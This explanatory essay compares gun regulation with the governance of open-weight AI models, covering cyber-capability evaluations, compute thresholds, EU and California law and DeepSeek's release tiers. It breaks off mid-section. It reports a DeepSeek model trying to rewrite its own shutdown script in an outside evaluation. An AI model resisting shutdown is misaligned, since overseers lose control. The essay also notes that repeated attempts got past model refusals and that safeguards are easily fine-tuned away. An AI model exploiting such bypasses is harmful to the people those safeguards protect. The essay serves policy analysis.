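# What firearms regulation teaches about governing open-weight AI models

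## How guns and open-weight models reach private hands

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. After release, the developer cannot take the model back, and no one can fix a fault in every copy or switch them all off, because copies are on computers the developer doesn't know about. Governments have begun to ask what, if anything, they should do about open-weight models that can help with cyberattacks or making biological weapons.

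Firearms regulation deals with an older version of this problem. Private owners already hold hundreds of millions of guns, most of which never harm anyone, and the authorities cannot monitor them all. Legislatures have tried bans on certain weapons, purchase licences, background checks, serial numbers, buybacks and safe-storage rules, and researchers have spent decades trying to measure the results.

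People on both sides of the argument over open-weight models already compare them to guns. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) considers the objection that only outlaws would ignore a ban, but points to the countries that banned guns anyway and became safer. *OSD 384*, a newsletter from the gun-rights group Open Source Defense, argues from the Second Amendment, the US constitutional right to bear arms, that dangerous technology belongs in many hands and so AI should be left alone. Both sides can use the comparison because guns and models are alike in some respects and quite different in others. The first difference is how each gets from maker to user.

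### From the factory to the gun owner

Most new guns in the United States go from a maker or importer to a wholesaler, then to a dealer, and then to the first buyer. All of these businesses need a federal licence. The dealer must also check the buyer and keep a record of the sale.

Gun makers report their production to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that oversees the trade. According to ATF's *Firearm Commerce Updates and New Analysis*, they produced 9.5 million ordinary firearms in 2023, down from a peak of 14.6 million in 2021. Importers brought in another 6 million, and about half a million were exported. The ten largest pistol makers produced 83 percent of the pistols made between 2016 and 2023, although 187 companies reported making them.

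No agency counts gun sales. The usual estimate starts from federal background checks, which the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the industry's trade association, adjusts to remove checks unrelated to a purchase. On that basis, *U.S. Civilian Gun Ownership Surpasses 500 Million*, published by the U.S. Concealed Carry Association, puts 2024 sales at more than 15 million guns, 3.5 percent fewer than the year before.

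A gun lasts for decades after that first sale and may have many owners. One of them may sell it privately, without being a licensed dealer, or a thief may take it. The first sale may also be a straw purchase, in which an eligible person buys a gun for someone else, often someone whom the law bars from buying. Even so, the illegal market draws mainly on the legal one. Everytown's *The Supply Side of Violence* reports that the vast majority of trafficked guns start out in a licensed dealer's stock. Everytown campaigns for stricter gun laws, but the claim follows from how the trade works, since almost every factory-made gun passes through a licensed dealer once. Homemade guns are the exception. HICRC (2026), a Harvard centre for research on injuries, estimates that there are about 10 million of them, half without a serial number.

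It is harder to establish how often guns leave the legal market by each of these routes. Much of the evidence comes from ATF's trafficking investigations, which cover only the trafficking that investigators noticed. The Smoking Gun's *ATF Releases New Data on Gun Trafficking* reports that the agency reviewed thousands of these investigations from 2017 to 2021.

The total number of guns is also an estimate, because the United States has no national register of ordinary guns. The Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, estimated that there were 120.5 guns for every 100 US residents in 2017. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), that was about 46 percent of the world's 857 million civilian guns, which works out at a little under 400 million. Vital City's *What We Know and Don’t Know About Guns* gives a range of 350 to 450 million, for a population of 340 million. American Rifleman's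 *Firearm Ownership Reaches New Record* reports the trade association's much higher figure of 506.1 million. That figure comes from production and import records for 1990 to 2023, which don't account for guns that later rusted through, were destroyed by police or were smuggled into Mexico. The Trace (2023), a news outlet that covers gun violence, also warns that production totals are not the number of guns in circulation. The lower estimates are probably more accurate.

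Yearly sales of 15 million guns are less than 4 percent of the existing stock of about 400 million. A law that applies only to new sales therefore changes the stock slowly, no matter how well it works at the point of sale.

### From the training run to the user's computer

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They start out producing nonsense, and the developer's computers gradually adjust them using an enormous quantity of text until the model's predictions become useful. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Developers then add safeguards, such as further training and filters, to try to make the model refuse or fail at harmful tasks.

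Training a model produces a file, and whoever holds the file can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and lets people use the model only through its own servers or a partner's. That developer can watch for misuse, ban a customer or fix a weak safeguard for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model gives the file away and loses those options.

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access to AI models, from models that no outsider can use to models released with their training data and code. Most models that people loosely call "open source" fall in the middle. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable releases with the standard definition of open source and found that none came with the information about training data that the definition requires.

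Publishing a model usually means uploading it to a host, a company that stores models for download or runs them for customers. The largest download host, Hugging Face, held more than 3 million public models by late 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the company's autumn report. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), which summarises the summer edition, reports that 1.5 percent of the models account for 99.2 percent of all downloads and that 85.6 percent have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. A rule that applied only to that 1.5 percent, roughly 45,000 models, would cover nearly everything that people download from the site.

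A user can then pass the file on, post it elsewhere or change it without any help from the developer. The most common change is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to alter what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, while someone else might fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Bengio and colleagues report that safeguards are much easier to remove from an open-weight model than from a closed one. A model made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing another is called a derivative. Qwen, the family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has more than 170,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. Some come from large firms. Most of the open-weight models with over 100 billion weights that US organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones.

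The last step is to run the model, and the hardware this takes depends largely on the model's size. Small models run on a laptop or a phone. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 percent of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent. But the most capable open-weight models are huge. The largest Chinese release in the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion weights, which at one byte per weight makes a file of nearly three terabytes. Few people own a machine that can run it. Everyone else must rent one from a cloud company or pay a host that has already installed the model.

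Unlike a gun maker, a host can therefore stop serving a model to all its customers in an afternoon. It can also take the file down, but neither step recalls copies that people have already downloaded. Bengio and colleagues expect removal from the main sites to deter many casual users, while determined users can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Compression is also steadily reducing the hardware a large model needs, so the dependence on rented machines may not last.

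### Who makes the leading models, and how far they trail

Most of the leading open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led all open-weight models in general ability in a comparison dated 3 December. The best American model in that comparison was Ergo, whose weights Amazon had released two days earlier.

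*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes that comparison by measuring the lag in days. The lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the open-weight model on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model is released, so Kimi's had reached 93 days by 3 December. Other estimates from the autumn range from two to five months. All these estimates leave out models that closed developers have built but not released.

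Regulators should care more about the lag in dangerous skills than the lag in general ability, and cyberattack is the dangerous skill that testers have measured best. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has tracked it since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares open-weight and closed models on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, ranging in difficulty from technical novice to expert. Models get five attempts at each task. The second is the "cyber range", a simulated network that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly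 20 hours.

The testers then matched each open-weight model to a closed model that performed similarly and counted the months between their releases. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, which the US company Anthropic had released four months earlier, in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI therefore put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

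AISI regards the result from the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges, and they contain no defenders who might notice an intruder. The testers also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so those models may be slightly stronger than they appeared. Safeguards had little effect. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal. Price was not an obstacle either. One full run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

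Newer tests do not show the gap closing steadily. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint exercise with the US government's testing centre, found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but well short of the best closed models. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models, though it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. In a test of 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, it never turned a flaw into full control of the target, while the best US models did so in about 20 cases. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, later placed the newer GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models and 6 to 7 months behind the closed ones. The closed models have meanwhile improved further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra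 and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that in every completed run the two OpenAI models broke into a much better defended network, one that their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken into.

Six months, give or take a couple of months, is a reasonable estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models in cyber skills, with no clear trend within 2026. AISI treats this lag as time for defenders who have the best closed models to repair their systems before similar skills become available without safeguards. The lag also limits what a rule on any single release can achieve. If a government blocks one open-weight model, another developer, perhaps in another country, may publish an equally capable one a few months later.

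The same fact complicates the usual test for whether a release is acceptable. That test is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. When a similarly capable model is already on the internet, one more adds little marginal risk, but Bengio and colleagues caution that a series of small increases can add up to a large one.

### Where guns and models differ

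| | Gun | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Materials, machining and labour for each one | Close to nothing: storage and an internet connection |
| Wear | Slow; a well-kept gun works for decades | None |
| Identity of each unit | A serial number on almost every factory-made gun | None; all copies of a file are the same, and derivatives differ from it in countless ways |
| Crossing a border | A metal object that customs officers can find | A download |
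| Share of lawful use | The great majority | Probably the great majority, but nobody can observe private copies |
| What else is needed to do harm | Ammunition, and a person within range | Computing hardware, usually some skill, and a reachable target or physical materials |
| How fast it becomes outdated | Over decades | Within months, compared with the best models; its own abilities do not fade |

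The difference in the first row weakens the comparison most. Guns are separate objects, so when a check or a seizure keeps one from a dangerous person, that person has one fewer gun and must spend money and effort to get another. Taking a copy of a model from someone who can download another achieves nothing. Controls that count, mark or confiscate units are therefore less likely to work for models than controls on makers, hosts and hardware.

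Borders distinguish guns from open-weight models less than the table suggests, because guns cross them too. Between 2019 and 2023, police in 65 foreign countries recovered 20,072 guns that ATF traced to legal US exports, nearly half of them in Canada. But each gun had to be physically transported, while people around the world can download a model after a single upload in Hangzhou or Seattle.

Two rows of the table show differences that help regulators of models. A frightened teenager can kill someone with nothing more than a loaded gun, whereas an AI-assisted attack on a hospital network or an attempt to grow a pathogen still needs machines, materials or access that someone else may control. Newer models also overtake older ones quickly. A ten-year-old pistol is nearly as dangerous as a new one, while defenders can fix the software flaws that last year's model could find. Age makes a model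 less dangerous only where defences improve, though, and a model that can give sound advice on making a toxin will give the same advice in ten years.

### How to read the evidence on gun laws

Gun laws are hard to evaluate because nobody assigns them at random. States with strict laws differ from states with lax ones in wealth, policing, city size and how many guns people already own, and any of these may explain a difference in deaths. Single studies often contradict each other. The most useful guide is *The Science of Gun Policy*, a review by the US research organisation RAND (2026), which published the fifth and last scheduled edition in January. It covers the effects of 18 types of policy on outcomes such as suicide, violent crime, mass shootings and defensive gun use, and draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition.

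For each pairing of a policy with an outcome, the reviewers grade the strength of the evidence. The scale, which dates from the first edition in 2018, has five levels:

- No studies: no research met the reviewers' standards.
- Inconclusive: studies of similar quality disagree, or a lone study found only an uncertain effect.
- Limited: at least one sound study found a statistically significant effect, meaning one larger than chance would easily produce, even if others found nothing clear.
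- Moderate: at least two sound studies found significant effects in the same direction, and no study of equal or better quality contradicts them.
- Supportive: at least three sound studies point the same way, and they use at least two independent sets of data.

A grade measures confidence that an effect exists, not the size of the effect, so a law with "supportive" evidence may save fewer lives than one with "limited" evidence. A law whose evidence is "inconclusive" may still have an effect; often too few states have passed it, or they passed it too recently, for anyone to tell. Grades change as studies accumulate, and the new edition rates the evidence that purchase licences may reduce homicides as stronger than earlier editions did.

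Many of the studies behind such grades use the synthetic control method. Estimating a law's effect requires knowing what would have happened without it, and no single other state is a good enough comparison. The method therefore compares the state under study with a weighted average of several states that did not pass the law. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The researcher chooses them so that the average follows the state as closely as possible in the years before the law. The estimated effect is the gap between the state and the average after the law.

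Suppose State A passes a law at the end of year 3, and States B and C never do. The figures are invented and show gun homicides per 100,000 people.

| Year | State A | State B | State C | Synthetic A (60% B, 40% C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| 4 (law in force) | 5.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 6.2 |

A weighted average of 60 percent B and 40 percent C matches State A exactly for three years. In year 4 the average is 0.6 × 5.0 + 0.4 × 8.0 = 6.2, while State A's real rate is 5.5. The estimated effect is a reduction of 0.7, or about 11 percent. Comparing State A only with itself before and after the law would have shown a small rise and made the law look like a failure.

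To judge whether chance could have produced the gap, researchers repeat the exercise on states that passed no law, as if each had passed one. If State A's gap is the largest among 20 states, chance alone would produce that ranking about one time in 20. But if State A also hired a thousand police officers in year 4, the gap would include their effect as well as the law's. The result can also change with the choice of comparison states, and if the match is poor in the early years, the later gap is meaningless.

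Regulators of open-weight models have no comparable evidence, and this method would be hard to borrow because it needs places that the change did not reach, while a published model reaches every country on the same day. Researchers might still compare jurisdictions that impose different duties on hosts or cloud companies. They would need a reliable count of the harm, but there is no equivalent of the death certificates that record gun homicides for crimes committed with the help of a downloaded model.

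## Restricting the most dangerous classes before they are sold

Most gun laws regulate the buyer or the sale, but a few restrict a whole class of weapon for all buyers. US federal law has restricted machine guns since 1934, and from 1994 to 2004 it also restricted "assault weapons", a loosely defined group of military-style semi-automatic guns. Registered machine guns are almost never used in crime. The assault-weapon ban had little measurable effect before it expired, and the Supreme Court is now considering whether states may have such bans.

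### Machine guns

The National Firearms Act of 1934 defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". A semi-automatic gun fires one shot for each pull, so an examiner can usually tell the two apart on a firing range. Some cases are disputed. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that a bump stock, an accessory that uses a rifle's recoil to fire it rapidly, does not make the rifle a machine gun, because the trigger still functions once for every shot.

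In 1934, Congress required machine gun owners to register their guns and put a $200 tax on making or transferring one, but it did not ban them. The tax was roughly the price of a new Thompson submachine gun. The procedure is much the same today. The buyer sends ATF an application with fingerprints and a photograph, pays the tax, and cannot take the gun home until the agency has checked the buyer and approved the transfer. The tax on machine guns is still $200, so after inflation it deters buyers much less than it did in 1934.

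The supply of machine guns available to civilians stopped growing in 1986, when Congress barred them from owning any made after 19 May of that year. Police forces, the military and some licensed businesses can still get new ones. Everyone else can buy only from the fixed stock of older registered guns. ATF counted 175,977 of these in 2016, less than one in 2,000 of all privately owned guns, and a typical one now costs tens of thousands of dollars.

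ATF's director told Congress in the mid-1980s that registered machine guns were used in too few crimes to be a law enforcement problem. Writers on the subject usually count two murders committed with registered machine guns since 1934, though no agency publishes an official figure. Most illegal machine guns that police now find are ordinary guns fitted with a conversion device.

It is hard to say how much of this record is due to the law, because people who send fingerprints to the government and wait months for a gun are unlikely to be planning a robbery. The law also took effect in every state at once, so researchers have no comparison group. But these crimes were already rare before the 1986 freeze, which suggests that registration and approval mattered at least as much as the freeze did.

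### The assault-weapon ban

The 1994 ban had no single property like the trigger test to rely on. It named certain models and then defined the rest by their features. A semi-automatic rifle with a detachable magazine was an assault weapon if it had at least two of the following:

- a folding or telescoping stock
- a pistol grip that stuck out below the action
- a bayonet mount
- a flash suppressor, or a threaded barrel that could take one
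- a grenade launcher

None of these features changes how fast a rifle fires or how powerful its cartridge is, though supporters of bans reply that some of them make rapid fire easier to control. Manufacturers could comply by removing parts. Colt sold a version of its AR-15 rifle without the bayonet mount and flash suppressor, and the maker of the TEC-9 pistol modified it and renamed it the AB-10, for "after ban".

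The law also banned new magazines holding more than ten rounds, but people could keep and resell the guns and magazines they already had. Christopher Koper, Daniel Woods and Jeffrey Roth, who evaluated the ban for the US Justice Department in 2004, put the existing stock at about 1.5 million assault weapons and 25 million large magazines, with millions more old magazines arriving from abroad. They found that after 1994, assault weapons made up a smaller share of crime guns in the cities they studied, but criminals' use of other guns with large magazines held steady or rose, which offset the decline. The evaluators expected any effect of renewing the ban to be small, perhaps too small to measure.

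Later research has focused on mass shootings, where large magazines ought to matter most. RAND rates the evidence on whether assault-weapon bans affect mass shootings as "inconclusive" and the evidence that magazine bans reduce them as "limited", as quoted by NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association. Andrew Morral, who helps lead RAND's gun research, told CBS News that the magazine limits often passed alongside assault-weapon bans would seem to reduce how many bullets someone can fire in a short time.

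Campaigners on each side go further than these ratings. Everytown cites an estimate that keeping the federal ban from 2005 to 2022 could have prevented 38 public mass shootings. Such an estimate depends on a projection of what would have happened had the ban stayed in force, and on how a mass shooting is defined. RAND warns that different definitions give inconsistent counts and trends. According to The Smoking Gun's *New Report Assault Weapons Lead to Surge in Mass Shooting Victims*, all ten of the mass shootings with the most deaths or injuries since 2016 involved both an assault weapon and a large magazine. But people who plan to shoot many others may choose such weapons deliberately, so the pattern cannot show how many they would have shot with something else. NRA-ILA argues that determined killers will find the means whatever the law. They may find a way to kill someone, but that doesn't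 settle how many people they could shoot with a smaller magazine.

After the federal ban ended, these rifles became far more common. In The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court to Decide Fate of State and Local Gun Bans*, an NRA official says Americans own them "by the tens of millions". Their popularity now matters legally because the Supreme Court held in 2008 that the Second Amendment protects weapons in common use for lawful purposes, but not "dangerous and unusual" ones. On 30 June 2026 the Court agreed to hear challenges to bans in Connecticut and in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. According to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney, the question is whether the Constitution guarantees a right to possess "AR-15 platform and similar semiautomatic rifles". Bragg (2026), in *Supreme Court asks*, describes it as whether these rifles are too popular to ban. The justices appeared divided at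 the hearing on 2 December, according to Scripps News' *Supreme Court seems split on whether assault weapons bans violate the Second* (2026), and their decision will affect about a dozen states.

The machine-gun law defined the weapon by what it does, and it passed before many people owned one. The assault-weapon ban had neither advantage. Magazines help show that timing matters on its own. A ten-round limit is as easy to check as a trigger, but it did little in its first decade because tens of millions of larger magazines were already in circulation.

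### Measuring a dangerous ability

Timing matters even more for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot recall it at all after release. Any restriction on a class of models must therefore take effect before release, so someone must decide in advance which models belong to the class.

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest thing to measure. A common approximation is six times the number of weights active at each step times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active weights and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

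Compute is a useful measure for regulators because developers can estimate it before training starts, and a rule based on it leaves most small companies and universities alone. But it is a proxy for danger, like the bayonet mount. V3 was among the best open-weight models of its time and used only a third of the compute at which European law presumes a model to be especially risky. Developers can also get more ability from the same compute through distillation, in which they train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. As training methods improve, any fixed threshold will also catch weaker models and miss stronger ones.

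The alternative is to test what the model can do. A rule might apply to any model that can break into a simulated company network without help. This is much closer to the machine-gun definition, but the result is less certain than that of a test that involves pulling a trigger. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at The Last Ones, which by the usual statistical calculation is compatible with a true success rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. Even a low rate could matter, because an attacker can keep trying. If the true rate were 10 percent and the attempts were independent, 20 attempts would give an 88 percent chance of at least one success.

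The result also depends on how hard the testers try, since a quick test may miss an ability that better instructions, more computing time or extra software would reveal. An open-weight model needs testing without the filters that a developer runs on its own servers, because those filters do not come with the download. Ideally, testers would also try to alter the model before testing it.

A sensible rule could use compute to decide which developers must test, and the test results to decide what they may release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly argues for tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety and on context. One reason for clear thresholds, given in Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, is that one serious misuse could turn the public against open models altogether. Supporters of openness therefore have their own reason to want thresholds set early.

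### What the law requires before release

No law in Europe or the United States yet requires an official to approve each transfer of any open-weight model, as US law does for machine guns. Existing rules mostly require developers to test models and publish information.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating the release itself. It exempts most open models from some documentation duties if their licences are free and their weights are public. The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold on other grounds, including its abilities, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is not so risky. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft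 and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed. These duties have applied since August 2025 to new models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but the order can't remove copies on private computers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. It places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a report on what they assessed. The law does not exempt open-weight models, since it counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deploying it. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither law requires developers to get the state's permission before releasing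 a model, and a lab with little revenue can publish a very capable model while avoiding most of the duties.

The federal government's voluntary review of advanced models before release reportedly excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy's essay, which points to countries that banned guns, argues for including them. Excluding them is odd if the review is meant to catch dangerous abilities early, because the last chance to fix an open model is before release.

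### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

The most detailed rules for open weights come from a developer, DeepSeek, which published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks on 3 December 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will now approve a model separately for its own online service and for download, so approval for the service does not permit release of the weights.

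The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer a model or shut it down. DeepSeek tests each model it is considering releasing for download in all four areas, without the filters its online service uses. In an outside evaluation by Concordia AI about a week earlier, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's filters and 12 percent with them.

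DeepSeek then places the model in a tier for each area, as Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | Pass the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the leading closed models | Further risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
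| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | All of this, plus documented evidence that the remaining risk is well below the company's red lines |

Under L3, DeepSeek will not publish the weights unless it can show a sufficient "safety margin", the gap between the remaining risk and the level it considers unacceptable. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that the tiers are not based on an overall ranking. This matters because a model could be mediocre in general and still be the best available at, say, planning a cyberattack.

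This is close to the approach that the history of machine guns supports, which is to measure a model's abilities before anyone outside has the file. But the tiers are relative to other models, so their boundaries move. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a cyberattack test and the best closed model scores 80. A candidate scoring 65 is in L2. If a rival publishes a model scoring 70 the next day, the same candidate drops to L1 and faces fewer conditions, although its abilities haven't changed. The red lines are supposed to stop this from going too far, but they rest on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers. ChinaTechNews also reports that DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of the margin for L3 models.

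DeepSeek also enforces the policy itself. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams including security, law, policy and product, and it can invite outside experts. The teams that evaluate models must be independent of those that release them. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interest. The policy is only days old and won't really be tested until DeepSeek wants to publish a model that its own rules require it to hold back.

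### Marginal risk and the case for open defenders

DeepSeek's lowest tier applies the idea of marginal risk by placing the fewest conditions on models weaker than one already available for download. The best objection to strict release rules also rests on marginal risk. It resembles the argument that banning one semi-automatic rifle achieves little while shops sell another that works the same way.

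The objection depends on what counts as already available. A closed model is less useful to an attacker than an open-weight model with the same abilities, because the closed model's developer can refuse requests and close accounts. Releasing an open-weight model may therefore add a good deal of risk even if closed models already have the same abilities. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would stop small increases in risk from adding up, but only if other developers observed it too.

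Supporters of open models also argue that restrictions would hurt defenders. More than 200 companies and organisations, including Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Hugging Face, signed Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that a model's faults are easier to find when many independent people examine it. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

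Hugging Face provided an example that same month, when it used GLM-5.2 for defensive security work. A security team can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending sensitive records to another company, and no outside provider can mistake the work for an attack and block it. This one case shows that defenders have a real need for such models, but not that they gain more from them than attackers do.

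Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded a few days later with a statement of the company's position. He opposed a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He wanted to require that any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, while weaker models would be exempt. He said the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

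The letter and Amodei both oppose prohibition, so the two sides agree on more than the public argument suggested. They disagree about whether wide access favours defenders. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Both sides also have money at stake, because Anthropic competes with free models and many of the signatories make them, host them or sell the chips that run them.

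Whether a capability helps defenders as much as attackers probably depends on the type of attack. In cybersecurity, the same ability helps both sides, because a defender can use a model to find a flaw and fix it before anyone exploits it. Knowing how to make a pathogen more dangerous is much less useful to people developing a vaccine. This favours setting a separate threshold for each risk, as DeepSeek's policy does, and making the one for biology stricter. Benefits, like risks, should be judged by what a new model adds to existing ones. If it adds little for attackers because similar models exist, it may add equally little for defenders, unless it is cheaper or easier to run.

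### Counting defensive uses

Gun researchers have tried for decades to measure the same kind of benefit, and their estimates of how often Americans use guns in self-defence differ by a factor of 25 or more. The criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz surveyed about 5,000 adults by telephone in 1993. Roughly 1.3 percent reported a defensive use in the past year, which implies about 2.5 million uses among 190 million adults. William English's 2021 survey of gun owners put the figure at about 1.7 million a year. Estimates from the federal National Crime Victimization Survey, which has a far larger sample, are usually between 60,000 and 100,000 a year.

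Much of the gap comes from whom the surveys ask about self-defence. The federal survey asks only people who have already reported being the victim of a crime or an attempted crime. It misses people who scared off a stranger and never thought of it as a crime, as well as those who would rather not tell the government about a gun. The private surveys ask everyone in the sample, so they risk overcounting. The public health researcher David Hemenway has pointed out that when an event is rare, a few false reports can outnumber the true ones.

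Suppose that 5 people in a sample of 5,000 used a gun in self-defence last year, which would mean 190,000 uses nationally. If just 60 of the other 4,995 misremember the date, exaggerate or lie, the survey records 65 uses and the national estimate rises to about 2.5 million. False denials cannot offset these errors, because only five people have a true use to conceal. Kleck has replied that people often hide real incidents, particularly when they were carrying the gun illegally. The true figure is probably well below 2.5 million, but the surveys can't show how far below.

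Even an exact count of defensive gun uses would not settle whether to restrict a particular class of gun. Someone who defended a home with a pistol did not need a machine gun, and might have managed as well with a ten-round magazine as with a thirty-round one. Regulators would need to know how many defensive uses failed, or would have failed, without the restricted weapon, and no survey measures that. Similarly, a regulator deciding on a model's release needs to know how many attacks defenders could stop only with that model's weights, and not with an older open-weight model or a closed one. Security teams could start to supply this information by recording which model they used in each incident, what else they had tried, and why the alternatives failed.

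## Licensing the buyer

Some US states have permit-to-purchase laws, which require a person to get a licence from the police or another authority before buying a handgun. Connecticut adopted such a law in 1995, and Missouri repealed one in 2007. Studies of both states link licensing to fewer gun deaths, though their estimates of the reduction differ. AI developers have tried something similar by giving a model's weights only to people they approve. This has worked much less well, because any approved person can share copies of the weights with everyone else.

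### How a purchase licence works

Connecticut has one of the stricter licensing laws. Applicants must go to the police in person, give fingerprints for a criminal record check, and take eight hours of safety training. The licence lasts five years, but the state revokes it sooner if the holder becomes ineligible to own a gun. Every handgun transfer requires a licence, including a private sale. Webster (2022) compares these terms with Missouri's simpler law, under which buyers applied in person to the local sheriff for a licence that was valid for 30 days. Daniel Webster, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University who favours licensing, has co-written most of the main studies of these laws.

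A local official may also have information that a national database lacks. Williams (2021), in *Gun Violence in Black and White*, notes that Missouri's sheriffs could consult arrest records and civil proceedings that the federal check leaves out.

The check at a gun shop has few of these steps. The buyer fills in a form and the dealer sends the details to the FBI, which usually answers within minutes. If the FBI hasn't answered after three business days, the dealer may complete the sale, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*. Federal law doesn't require fingerprints, training or contact with the police. A comprehensive background check law extends this quick check to private sales but doesn't add the missing steps.

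Those steps could deter a straw purchaser, who has a clean record and will pass a shop check but may not want to visit a police station and leave fingerprints. They could also protect someone in a suicidal crisis, who may have a clean record too, because an application that takes weeks gives the crisis time to pass.

### Connecticut and Missouri

*Association between Connecticut's permit-to-purchase handgun law and homicides* (Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues, 2015) estimates that Connecticut's gun homicide rate over the law's first ten years was 40 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. The estimate uses the synthetic control method, which compares a state with a weighted average of others. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, puts the reduction at 296 deaths. Homicides by other means did not fall in the same way, which supports the case for the law, since a general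 decline in violence would probably have reduced both.

Missouri allows the opposite test, because it repealed an 86-year-old licensing law in August 2007. In a 2014 evaluation, Webster, Cassandra Crifasi and Jon Vernick measured the change in Missouri's gun homicides after the repeal and subtracted the change in other states over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. Using data through 2010, they found a 23 percent increase.

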